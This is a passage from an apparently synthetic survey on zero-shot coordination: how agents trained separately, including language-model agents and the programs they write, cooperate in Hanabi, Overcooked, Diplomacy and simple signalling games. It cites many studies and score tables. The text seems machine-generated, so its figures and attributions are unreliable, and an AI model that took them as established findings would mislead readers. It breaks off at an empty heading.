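Lauffer and colleagues enforce the rule by giving each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent tries only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator plays so that the agent's best response also serves the designer's goal, such as failing when paired with the rest of the population. The designer discards the manipulator after training.

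Taken literally, the rule would still allow the trick with the plate. The saboteur is a best response to a team-mate who always picks the plate up, because the sabotage never happens with that team-mate. Lauffer and colleagues add a safeguard that should help. They also give each agent a small amount of ordinary, rewarded practice with the agents it will later face, so it has some reason to behave sensibly with them.

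### When the population covers the wrong partners

Even when its policies are genuinely incompatible, a population can miss some conventions. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a game in which two players must meet in one of four corners. A complete population needs a policy for each corner, and LIPO's objective gives it a score of 36 − 48α, where α is the weight on incompatibility. A population with two policies for corner A, two for corner B and none for the other corners scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. An agent trained with the second population will fail with partners who head for the missing corners.

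Agents also do worse when their training partners use some conventions far more often than others. Self-play produced this imbalance in a test in *ConventionPlay*. Sampling every convention equally often during training raised the final agent's score by up to 40% when the partners it was scored with were spread evenly over the conventions.

Training with a population of self-play partners does not solve the lever game. The partners spread over the nine levers that give a reward of 1, and none settles on the lever that gives 0.9. With 32 finished partners, at least four must share a lever, so an agent that pulls the most popular one scores an average of at least 4/32, or 0.125, in training, while pulling the 0.9 lever would score nothing. The most popular lever in a second designer's population will usually be different, so the two designers' agents still score only about 0.11 on average when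 paired.

More variety does not solve this, because the ordinary levers remain slightly better than the safe one even when the population has one partner on each lever. An ordinary lever is therefore the correct choice with those partners, but another designer's agent is not one of them. That agent has gone through the same reasoning and could have chosen the safe lever if both designers had used a method for finding it.

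Hu and colleagues make the same point about the lever game, and they list population training among their failed attempts at Hanabi. They trained two populations of four agents, in which every agent practised with the others. Pairs from the same population averaged about 23.5 points and mixed pairs about 20. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, and the mixed pairs did that well only because the agents seldom gave colour hints. Unlike in Fictitious Co-Play, the partners learned together, and a group that learns together can settle on a private convention just as a pair can.

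Gessler and colleagues did test Fictitious Co-Play, in the six OvercookedV2 kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe.

| How the uninformed cook can learn the recipe | Fictitious Co-Play with its own copy | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play | Other-play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner presses a button, small kitchen | 64 | 46 | 4 |
| Partner presses a button, ring-shaped kitchen | 86 | 6 | −9 |
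| Deliveries succeed or fail, small kitchen | 35 | 6 | −3 |
| Deliveries succeed or fail, wide kitchen | 95 | 23 | −11 |
| Partner puts an ingredient in the pot, small kitchen | 22 | 1 | 47 |
| Partner puts an ingredient in the pot, wide kitchen | 45 | 13 | 62 |

Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score of the methods tested in the first four kitchens and the worst in the last two. All the scores are low compared with the 145 or more that ordinary self-play agents earn with the partners they trained with. Gessler and colleagues suggest that their population may have been too small. They also point out that the agent never practised with a copy of itself, so a copy was an unfamiliar partner. Each agent's partner is also unfamiliar in cross-play, where both agents have learned to follow partners with fixed habits but not to set a convention for the other to follow.

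### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to self-play with a single partner and varied the task. They first tried this in a simple game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score while they stand on two different green squares. In the standard version, both squares are equally far from both players, so a self-play pair settles on an arbitrary rule, such as "red goes up, blue goes down". A Fictitious Co-Play agent can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails if the squares move.

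Jha and colleagues trained their agent with the squares and starting points in random positions, excluding the standard version. With unfamiliar partners, it scored 0.931 on the standard version, where a player who reacted perfectly would score 0.955.

They then wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens and held back the five standard ones for testing. In those five, agents from separate runs of their method worked together better on average than agents trained there with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. (E3T is self-play in which the partner makes some random moves and the agent learns to predict what the partner will do.) In 100 other new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero. These zeros are weak evidence about conventions, because each of those agents had trained in only one kitchen and could not cook in another.

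In a trial with 80 people in two of the standard kitchens, the cross-environment agents delivered more than Fictitious Co-Play agents but less than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated the cross-environment agents the most adaptable and least frustrating partners, and these agents bumped into people least often. They may have delivered less than the E3T agents partly because they moved out of people's way.

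Random layouts discourage rules that depend on a particular kitchen, such as "an onion on the third counter from the left means onion soup", but not rules that work in any kitchen, such as "always pass on the left". Jha and colleagues recognise that agents from separate runs could score well together just because they all learned the same habit, such as walking clockwise. They therefore also paired agents trained by different methods, and their own agents still did well. But neither cook had private information in any of these kitchens, so the method remains untested on the kind of signalling that agents fail at in OvercookedV2.

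### Partners who can also adapt

An agent trained only with partners whose habits are fixed learns to follow their conventions. If a partner starts with a convention that earns a reward of 5 but could also play one that earns 10, a follower settles for 5. Two followers may do even worse, because each may wait for the other to commit to a convention.

*ConventionPlay* addresses this with three stages of training. The first produces self-play agents, each with one fixed convention. In the second, new agents each train with partners from several of the conventions but never all of them, so each learns to adapt within a limited range. The final agent trains with partners from both stages. It must find out during the game whether its partner can switch to a better convention, and follow the partner's convention if not.

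The table compares it with Fictitious Co-Play on three tasks in which every convention has a different value. The scores are normalised averages over five training runs.

| Task | Fictitious Co-Play, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Fictitious Co-Play, adaptable partners | ConventionPlay, adaptable partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose matching actions for 20 rounds | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
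| Meet at one of six landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Build an object with shared tools | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

When a partner in the matching game always used the least valuable convention, the ConventionPlay agent tried alternatives for three to six rounds before adopting it. Most other agents adopted it within three. The extra rounds slightly lower the ConventionPlay agent's score with fixed partners in this game, but raise it considerably with adaptable partners.

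The adaptable partners in the table came from the same procedure that produced the ConventionPlay agent's training partners, which gives it an advantage, although it also outperformed the other agents when paired with adaptable partners that the researchers wrote by hand. None of the test groups included a second ConventionPlay agent. If separate designers all adopted the method, their agents would be paired with each other, and they might waste many rounds with each trying to lead.

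### People as the source of partners

Designers who want an agent to work with people can also use records of human play. The simplest way is to train the agent with a partner that imitates those people, but the imitation often plays worse than they do, and the agent may learn to exploit its blunders. Designers can also start self-play from a network trained on human games, but self-play can then drift away from human conventions.

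Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, keep the human influence in place throughout self-play. Each simulated player maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π, τ)

where τ is a fixed network that imitates people. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when π matches τ and grows as the two move apart. If Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

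τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

In the corridor, suppose a safe pass earns 1 and people keep left 70% of the time. With a partner who behaves as people do, keeping left is worth 0.7 and keeping right 0.3. The robot then keeps left 78% of the time at λ = 1 and 99% of the time at λ = 0.1. The reward makes the robot favor left even more than people do, so separate runs that use the same human data should end on the same side.

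No single λ describes every player, so Bakhtin and colleagues draw it at random during training. The simulated players then range from close imitators of people to players who mostly pursue reward. The agent, Diplodocus, plays with a low λ but models the other players as having a range of λ values. Its two versions, Low and High, are named after the smallest λ used in training.

They tested it in a 200-game Diplomacy tournament in which players could not talk. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. To discourage collusion, participants earned an hourly wage regardless of their results. Four agents played 50 games each. The table shows their ranks among the 43 players with at least five games, based on a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents. An equal share of the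 points would be 14.3%.

| Player | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% |
| Best response to imitated people | 6 | 23% |
| DORA, self-play without human data | 32 | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points for the agents and 6 for the highest-ranked person, so Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than the best response to imitated people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much less likely to be due to chance. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

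The difference between the two uses of human data is clearer in games among agents. In a mixed group of Diplomacy programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. An agent trained as a best response to imitated people scored 18%, and one that only started self-play from human-trained networks scored 15%. Each score had a standard error of about one point. As training went on, the last agent became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High grew stronger and continued to predict them well.

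## Degrees of unfamiliarity between partners

Whether a convention is private or shared depends on which partners are considered. Suppose two firms build robots for the corridor. Firm A's program happens to start every robot with a 51% probability of keeping left, and after self-play the robots from all its training runs keep left. Firm B's program starts at 49%, and its robots all end up keeping right. Three runs from each firm make 30 ordered pairs of different runs. The 12 pairs within a firm score 10 points each and the 18 pairs across firms score nothing, so the average is 4. If Firm A tests only its own robots, it finds a self-play gap of 0, while someone who tests robots from all six runs finds a gap of 6.

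Published cross-play scores also depend on which partners an agent is tested with. The table orders the usual sets of partners by how little they have in common with that agent.

| Partner | What differs from the agent |
|---|---|
| Another run of the same code | The random starting point |
| Another implementation of the same method | Also the code, network or settings |
| An agent trained by another method | Also the training method |
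| An agent that imitates people | Also the source of its conventions, which is human play |
| A person | Everything except the game |

This order describes where a partner comes from. Scores do not always fall from one row to the next.

### Other runs and other implementations

Agents that differ only in their random seed can fail to cooperate. In two-player Hanabi, such agents failed when trained with the usual small entropy bonus but not with a large one. Forkel and colleagues also paired agents trained with different bonuses, and these pairs worked together almost perfectly if both bonuses were high and close to each other. Feed-forward networks, which receive only the latest observation, needed much higher bonuses to become compatible than networks with a memory of the game.

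Designers who share only the idea of a method will differ in many such details. Wolski and colleagues tested how much these differences matter for other-play in Yokai. They varied the network type and the entropy bonus, then finer points of the training code, such as the number of layers, the method of setting the network's starting weights and whether the learning rate falls over time. They trained 176 policies, eight for each of 22 implementations. They discarded the 11 implementations that averaged below 5 points in self-play, since a real designer could also do this before pairing agents with strangers.

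Among the other 11, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across implementations (4.75 to 4.94), so changing the code did not lower scores measurably more than changing the seed did. Wolski and colleagues conclude that the usual test between seeds is a reasonable substitute for testing between implementations, which requires more resources.

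That result is encouraging for other-play, but it covers only one method in one game, and a single team produced all the variants by changing details of the same base algorithm. Separate teams might interpret the method differently, list different symmetries or present the game to the network in another way. Such choices can matter a great deal, as changing the cooks' view did in OvercookedV2. The screening in Yokai also removed every feed-forward network, so the test left out a difference in architecture that affected compatibility in Hanabi.

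### Agents trained by other methods

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, separate two scores that the word "cross-play" can cover. For a training method α,

within-method score = the average of J(π, π′), with π and π′ from separate runs of α

between-method score = the average of J(π, π′), with π from α and π′ from any other method in the test pool

They collected 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine methods, 104 of them from earlier studies, and had every pairing play 2,500 games. The last column of the table below gives the scores with agents from three self-play methods not designed for playing with unfamiliar partners.

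| Training method | Self-play | Within method | Between methods | With agents not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with both | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with the prediction task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

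Off-belief agents scored highest when paired with one another and lowest when paired with agents trained by other methods. Lucas and Allen suggest that separate off-belief runs find the same policy, but that other methods are unlikely to find it and nothing makes it suit other partners. Other-play on its own helped SAD agents both within and between methods. Among agents that already had the prediction task, however, those with other-play scored 4.4 points higher within their method and no higher between methods.

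Zero-shot coordination assumes that the designers have agreed on a method, so these scores are not a fair test of off-belief learning or other-play as solutions to it. They show how much coordination depends on that agreement.

The between-method scores also depend on the pool. Of the 104 borrowed agents, 74 used SAD and only five used off-belief learning, so the off-belief agents were mostly paired with agents trained by one unrelated method. A pool with more similarly trained agents would have raised their average. Lucas and Allen point out that a pool full of methods designed for unfamiliar partners can also be biased, which is why they added the last column.

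Any-Play, the paper's own method, trains two agents together. At the start of each game, one receives a random number that sets its playing style. The other tries to work out the number from its partner's moves, and both earn a bonus when it succeeds. The first agent therefore develops distinguishable styles, while the second learns to play with all of them. The designer keeps the second agent. Any-Play had the best scores in the last two columns, but 14.2 out of 25 is still poor for agents that score 22.5 with their training partners.

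A test can also pair an agent with new partners that closely resemble its training partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number and then learns whether he was right. There are 24 ways to assign a different letter to each number, and each self-play pair settles on its own code. Ni and colleagues trained Bob with one collection of Alices and tested him with another, both generated by the same population method. A new Alice may use a code that Bob has not seen, but he has practised with partners of her kind. The test would not show whether Bob could cope with an Alice from another method, who might change her code halfway through.

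### Stand-ins for people

Testing with people is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built Hanabi agents that imitate human players. The data came from hanab.live players who use the H-group conventions, a large collection of agreed meanings and techniques that they combine in different ways.

Dizdarević and colleagues first trained networks to predict the next human move in 101,096 two-player games. Such networks play well in familiar positions but can play badly in unfamiliar ones. The two networks for two-player games scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies. The researchers then continued training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation, much as Bakhtin and colleagues had done for their Diplomacy agent. The resulting agents scored 0 in at most 0.1% of games, and their average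 scores rose to 22.55 and 22.97. To check that the agents still played like people, the researchers tested them on games left out of training. The agents predicted the human move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the networks trained only to imitate. When a hint token was available, they gave hints on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. The researchers left games between these agents and real people to future work.

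Other researchers can test an agent against these imitators online, for 1,000 games, but cannot download them, because entrants could then train with the test partners, who would no longer be unfamiliar. In the first two-player results, a level-4 off-belief agent averaged 21.04 without human data. An agent trained as a best response to imitated people averaged 19.41, Fictitious Co-Play 14.01, other-play 13.91 and plain self-play 10.16. The other-play agent's median score was 19, well above its average, so it usually played fairly well but sometimes failed completely. Some of these figures come from a single training run, which is weak evidence about a method whose runs may settle on different conventions.

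More human data closed most of the remaining gap. The best response that scored 19.41 had trained with an agent that imitated play in the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. Another best response, trained with an agent based on the full collection, scored 22.59, almost as much as the human-like agents score with each other.

Chirra and colleagues add a second stand-in, the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows hand-written rules. In *Empathy in Hanabi*, Will describes developing a rules-based Hanabi bot. Chirra and colleagues set theirs to Level 1 of the H-group conventions. At this level, players normally discard the oldest card they have had no hint about. A hint that includes this card may be a warning to keep it, while a hint about only newer cards generally means the partner should play one of them.

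Suppose the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple 2. A player learns that one of their newer cards is a 4. Taken literally, the hint means the card could be a 4 of any colour. Under the convention the card must be playable, so it is red, green or blue, and the player can safely play it. If a partner gives the same hint just to describe the card, the player could play a yellow or purple 4 and the team would lose a life.

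The table shows how agents trained by reinforcement learning did with each kind of partner.

| Training method | Own partner | Other runs | Imitators of people | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, low entropy bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

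The high entropy bonus raised the score between runs by almost 9 points but did not help with the imitators. The score with them was 2 points lower, though the low-bonus runs vary enough that this could be chance. Of the two off-belief agents, the one that coordinated slightly better with its other runs scored almost 5 points lower with the imitators. The two agents used different base algorithms, so the extra levels may not be the cause of the gap.

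No agent reached 6 points with the bot, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. The bot and the imitators both take their conventions from the H-group, yet they differ as partners, so "human-like" partners are not all alike. One likely reason is that the imitators take into account the whole game so far, including moves they did not expect, which Dizdarević and colleagues say lets them allow for a partner with other conventions. The imitators also learned from people who mix techniques, whereas the bot follows one fixed set of rules.

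The off-belief results also don't follow the order of the first table. Level-5 agents averaged 5.2 with agents trained by other methods, while level-4 agents averaged 19.70 with agents that imitate people, even though the imitators should be less familiar partners. The low score is probably because most agents in Lucas and Allen's pool were trained with SAD, which tends to settle on private meanings for hints.

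### People as partners

Human players also have conventions that work mainly within their own group. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning (2022)* describes Hanabi games in which people played with unfamiliar partners, either experts with more than 500 hours of play or AI agents. To hide which partners were AI, usernames were random and the agents paused before moving. Two agents built with human data did better overall than the experts, but the experts had a clear lead when playing with other experts. The agents tended to do better with everyone else. Each group played few games, so the pattern is uncertain, but it fits how advanced players practise. Many play mostly with people they know and refine their strategies together afterwards.

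People may not want to play again with an agent that scores well. Lucas and Allen describe experiments by Siu and colleagues with an agent that had excellent cross-play scores with other agents trained by the same method. People reacted strongly against it and preferred a different AI partner. Fukushima and colleagues summarise the same line of work as showing that people prefer rule-based agents to learned ones despite similar scores.

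### Agreement within one developer

Chirra and colleagues say that agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination. Their results for larger Hanabi teams show this most clearly.

| Players | Own partners | Other runs | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.66 | 24.59 | 7.18 |
| 4 | 24.54 | 24.43 | 8.85 |
| 5 | 23.70 | 23.60 | 11.94 |

They do not say which entropy bonus these agents used, but it was probably high, because Forkel and colleagues' low-bonus agents scored below 4 when agents from different training runs played together in teams of these sizes.

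A developer who trained such agents would find a self-play gap of about 0.1 points. More training runs would not reveal the problem, because the new agents would agree with the old ones. Another developer's agents might cooperate with these if they were trained with the same method, as the Yokai results suggest for other-play. But companies don't have to use the same method, and each could train agents that cooperate almost perfectly among themselves and fail with everyone else's. A developer has to test its agents with partners that someone else built to find out whether this has happened.

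## Language-model agents and conventions drawn from shared text

Agents from different developers may have more in common if they run on language models, the networks behind chatbots, which are trained on very large collections of text to continue a passage. An agent that learns the corridor from scratch receives only numbers, and Hu and colleagues assume that its designers share no names for its actions. A language model receives a description that contains the words "left" and "right" in a particular order, and it has already learned from many texts about how people pass each other. Two models trained on similar text may therefore pick the same side, although the rewards favour neither.

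The agents also need to rely on the same cue. If two agents heading toward each other must each pick a side, and one picks left because it comes first in the alphabet while the other picks right because most countries drive on the right, they will collide.

Researchers build agents from language models in two ways. A text agent reads the situation on each turn and chooses its next move. A code agent writes a program for both players before the game starts, which then runs without calling the model again. Hayler and colleagues treat each program as the counterpart of a training run. They measure self-play by pairing the two halves of one program, and cross-play by pairing halves of programs that models wrote separately.

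### Focal points

A cue that all the players notice can create a focal point, such as Grand Central Station for Schelling's subjects. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a salience function S, which scores how strongly each equilibrium e stands out to a player. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest S(e). Players who share the function and a way of breaking ties will choose the same equilibrium. If S is higher for left in one robot and higher for right in the other, they collide even though each has a clear favourite. Players with different functions can agree in special cases, for instance when both favour an option that the game's symmetries leave in place, such as the 0.9 lever.

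Nobody can observe S directly, so the researchers measure how often players match. If n players choose among m options and mⱼ of them choose option j, the coordination index is

CI = the sum, over all options j, of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The coordination index (CI) is the probability that two players drawn at random chose the same option. Multiplying it by the number of options, m, gives a normalised index, which is about 1 when everyone chooses at random. If ten players split 6, 2, 1 and 1 over four options, CI is 32/90, or 0.36, and the normalised index is 1.42.

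Aharon and colleagues gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told the models to just pick an answer, to guess what somebody else would pick, or to try to match a partner. They shuffled the order of the answers, and their main comparison pooled seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

When told just to pick, the models agreed with one another more than people did. This is a sign of similarity more than skill, since people with no reason to match anyone can follow their own tastes. The models' lead shrank when people tried to coordinate. The models did about as well as the Amsterdam participants but clearly worse than the Nottingham participants, whose questions depended more on cultural associations. On those questions, the models tended to choose whatever was in the middle.

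More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument, then took the first answer in the list, which is useless when a partner sees the list in another order. Asking the models for the option most salient to people also had little effect. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised their agreement to the human level or above in both sets of questions. A high index still means only that the models agree with each other, and their shared answer could be one that few people would give.

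The same study includes a game with some conflict of interest. Two players see a board of discs, and each assigns every disc to one of them. If they agree on a disc, its recipient earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. A simple way to avoid disputes is to give each disc to the nearer player, so that nearness works much as possession might. Tested against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B played much like an agent that follows this rule. It averaged 28.5 points and its human partners averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged only 18.8.

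### Opposite codes for the same light

Hayler and colleagues tested models on nine small games, each built around one difficulty. They told each model that its partner would be an independently developed agent and asked it to play well with such partners.

One of the games was Cat and Dog, in which Alice can safely earn the pair 5 points by removing the wall, or take a risk by signaling with a light, using a code that Bob may not share. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It then reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, which was the cat, and used the light. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed dog. Gemini used its code consistently enough to earn 10 points when paired with a copy of itself, so a developer who tested only Gemini would have seen no problem.

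Some codes carried no information. When the researchers gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light no matter which animal they saw. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall almost every time.

GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in only about 5% and nearly always turned the light on instead. Relying on a shared idea of what is natural makes sense with a copy if that idea is consistent, but the new information made the model more confident in a convention that it did not have. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so the pair averages 0 if he guesses and gets only 0.5 if he quits.

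Changing the wording also changed how the models played, even though the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the choice was between a red and a blue light. Qwen3-14B quit more often when the game was described in German. A German description would also disrupt any code based on alphabetical order, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), the reverse of the English order.

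Longer reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort because it more often assumed a shared code. The newer Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 0% of cases at low effort and 74% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, well below the older GPT-5.2.

### When names help and when they compete

Code agents relied on names and word order even more. Some of their programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so matched the cat with the light on. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matched the cat with the light off. The table gives average scores for programs written by five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

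| Game | Safe option | Own program | Another program by the same model | Program by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten-round version | 50 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two good codes | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one good code | 8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

In Cat and Dog, as in larger Hanabi teams, Gemini's and GPT-5.2's programs scored much higher with programs by the same model than with programs by other models, which the averages don't show. Separate programs by Gemini scored 10.0 together but averaged −1.6 with programs by other models. For GPT-5.2, the corresponding scores were 9.5 and −3.0.

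The ten-round version replaces the animals with a blue and a red lever, and the light with a square and a circle. The description lists the square before the circle, and Grok used that order to match the square with blue. Gemini used alphabetical order to match the circle with blue, and its output gave the reason that alphabetical order was more reliable because it did not depend on the prompt. Both rules are sensible attempts at a focal point, but they produce opposite codes.

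In Tiny Hanabi, each player holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees that choice before choosing. B is safe and can earn 8 points, but the pair can earn 10 if the first player uses A and C to show which card it holds. In the version with two good codes, the payoffs do not determine which letter should stand for which card, and conventional methods for playing with strangers score only 8. The language models matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order, and scored 9.5 even when paired with different models. A method that ignores names could not use this textual cue and would miss the extra points.

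The original game allows only one code that always earns 10, with A for card 2 and C for card 1. Methods that ignore names find it easily. GPT-5.2 also found this code, while Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and described this choice as natural. Programs written by different models averaged 6.5, less than they would have earned by always playing safe.

Hayler and colleagues built another game to isolate this conflict. One lever has a slightly higher payoff than the rest, at 1.01, and a different one has a big red arrow pointing to it. Choosing either lever would work if everyone did it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

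Text agents handled meaning better in a hint game, where a player shows one of their own cards to tell a partner which card to pick. The obvious move is to show a matching card. The agents did about as well as people, and a few of their failures came from overly elaborate reasoning. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a card identical to the target, but Grok 4.1 Fast treated it as the second item in a sorted list and picked the second card in its own sorted hand.

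### Deciding who goes first

Two of the games require the players to behave differently. In Narrow Tunnel, they start at opposite ends of a passage and have to swap places. Only one player fits on the middle tile, and if both try to enter it in the same turn, neither moves. They lose a point every turn. Hayler and colleagues based the game on a video of two Waymo cars that hesitated at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through.

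Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player goes first. If GPT-5.2's program controls the player heading right and Claude's controls the one heading left, both try to go first and block each other. If the programs swap players, both wait. An owner and an intruder face a similar choice, since either could yield.

Programs by four of the five models scored between −5.0 and −5.3 with their own partners, but averaged between −13.3 and −34.8 when paired with programs by other models. For three of the four models, separate programs by the same model also agreed almost perfectly with each other. The text agents seldom failed with copies of themselves, perhaps because they could reconsider after each turn.

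In Brittle Bridge, both players start on the same side of a five-tile bridge. If both are on it for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points. Grok 4.1 Fast named player 0 as the leader and had player 1 wait until the leader was nearly across. GPT-5.2 had both players hesitate at random until only one of them stepped on. The first rule depends on the player numbers the game assigns, while the second can separate the players without any agreement on who leads. A player following one of these rules may misread a partner following the other.

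### Shared written principles

In the original zero-shot coordination problem, designers are allowed to agree on a learning rule. Hayler and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models, a short text that every developer adds to its agents' instructions. Their version instructs agents to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. Agents must check whether an equivalent signal could replace the one in use, and whether two similar players could exchange roles. Other-play addresses roughly the same questions by relabelling the game.

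The table shows the effect on text agents playing with their own copies.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast alone | Grok with the principles | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with the principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Ten-round version | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5.6 | −5.9 | −8.9 | −8.4 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |

In Cat and Dog, the principles also solved the problem when the models came from different developers. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in all 16 pairings, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the models examples of good play in three other games worked much less reliably.

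In the ten-round version without the principles, the two models usually established a code in the early rounds and used it for the rest. With the principles, they gave up points for the safe option every time. Fewer games ended in failure, but the average score fell to 50.

On the bridge, Grok's agents stopped causing collapses and began waiting for each other to step on first. The share of games counted as failures rose from 14% to 30%, but the average score improved greatly because waiting lowers the score far less than a collapse does. Under the principles, neither player was to assume a role that could equally go to the other, but the players can't cross quickly unless one of them does.

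The principles helped code agents less. In Cat and Dog, the score when different models played together rose from −0.5 to 4.5. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two good codes, it fell from 9.5 to 7.1 because the principles steered the agents away from the alphabetical code that had been working.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 revise the text repeatedly, keeping changes that raised the cross-play scores of Grok's programs in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting advice begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It is about a third as long as the handwritten version and improved Grok's play as a text agent more than that version did. The gains were modest for programs written by different models.

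### Programs that the models can test

Newer models did far better in a study by Chirra and colleagues, who gave each one a workspace and up to two hours to write a program. The instructions, which were worded differently from run to run, asked for a program that would do well with independently written partners. The model could run its program, study the results and revise the program, but it could test only with partners it had written itself. It had no internet access and could not read the game's source code.

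The table shows the cross-play scores of two of the models, each over six runs, and the best score among the earlier methods they were compared with.

| How the uninformed cook can learn the recipe | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner presses a button, small kitchen | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Partner presses a button, ring-shaped kitchen | 83 | 150 | 130 |
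| Deliveries succeed or fail, small kitchen | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Deliveries succeed or fail, wide kitchen | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Partner puts an ingredient in the pot, small kitchen | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Partner puts an ingredient in the pot, wide kitchen | 62 | 211 | 203 |

The largest gains came in the two kitchens where the cooks have to work out a signal during the game. In one of Astra's programs, the informed cook places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient its partner adds. It reuses markers that had the right effect and tries another if nothing happens. When the same program plays the other cook, it treats a marker that changes after cooking starts as a correction. One of Fable's programs keeps 17 hypotheses about what its partner's position and direction might mean and updates them after deliveries. Off-belief agents cannot use a partner's past choices in this way.

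Weaker models could not do the same. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8 and 4 in those two kitchens.

In nine-card Yokai, Astra scored 7.3 in cross-play and Fable 7.0, compared with 4.8 for other-play. In a harder version, in which players have to remember the cards they have looked at, Astra scored 6.5 and Fable 6.9, while other-play scored zero and a small sample of human pairs averaged 5.7. With sixteen cards, both models reached 8.0 in a setting where self-play had failed to learn anything.

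Programs written by different models also worked together. In every OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting that Chirra and colleagues tried, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier method had scored when its own runs were paired. The best pairing was OpenAI's Astra with Anthropic's Fable. These results are stronger evidence than the scores in the table, because two runs of Astra share every parameter of the underlying model. Treutlein and colleagues' restriction would not allow designers to share that much.

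### Human conventions in writing

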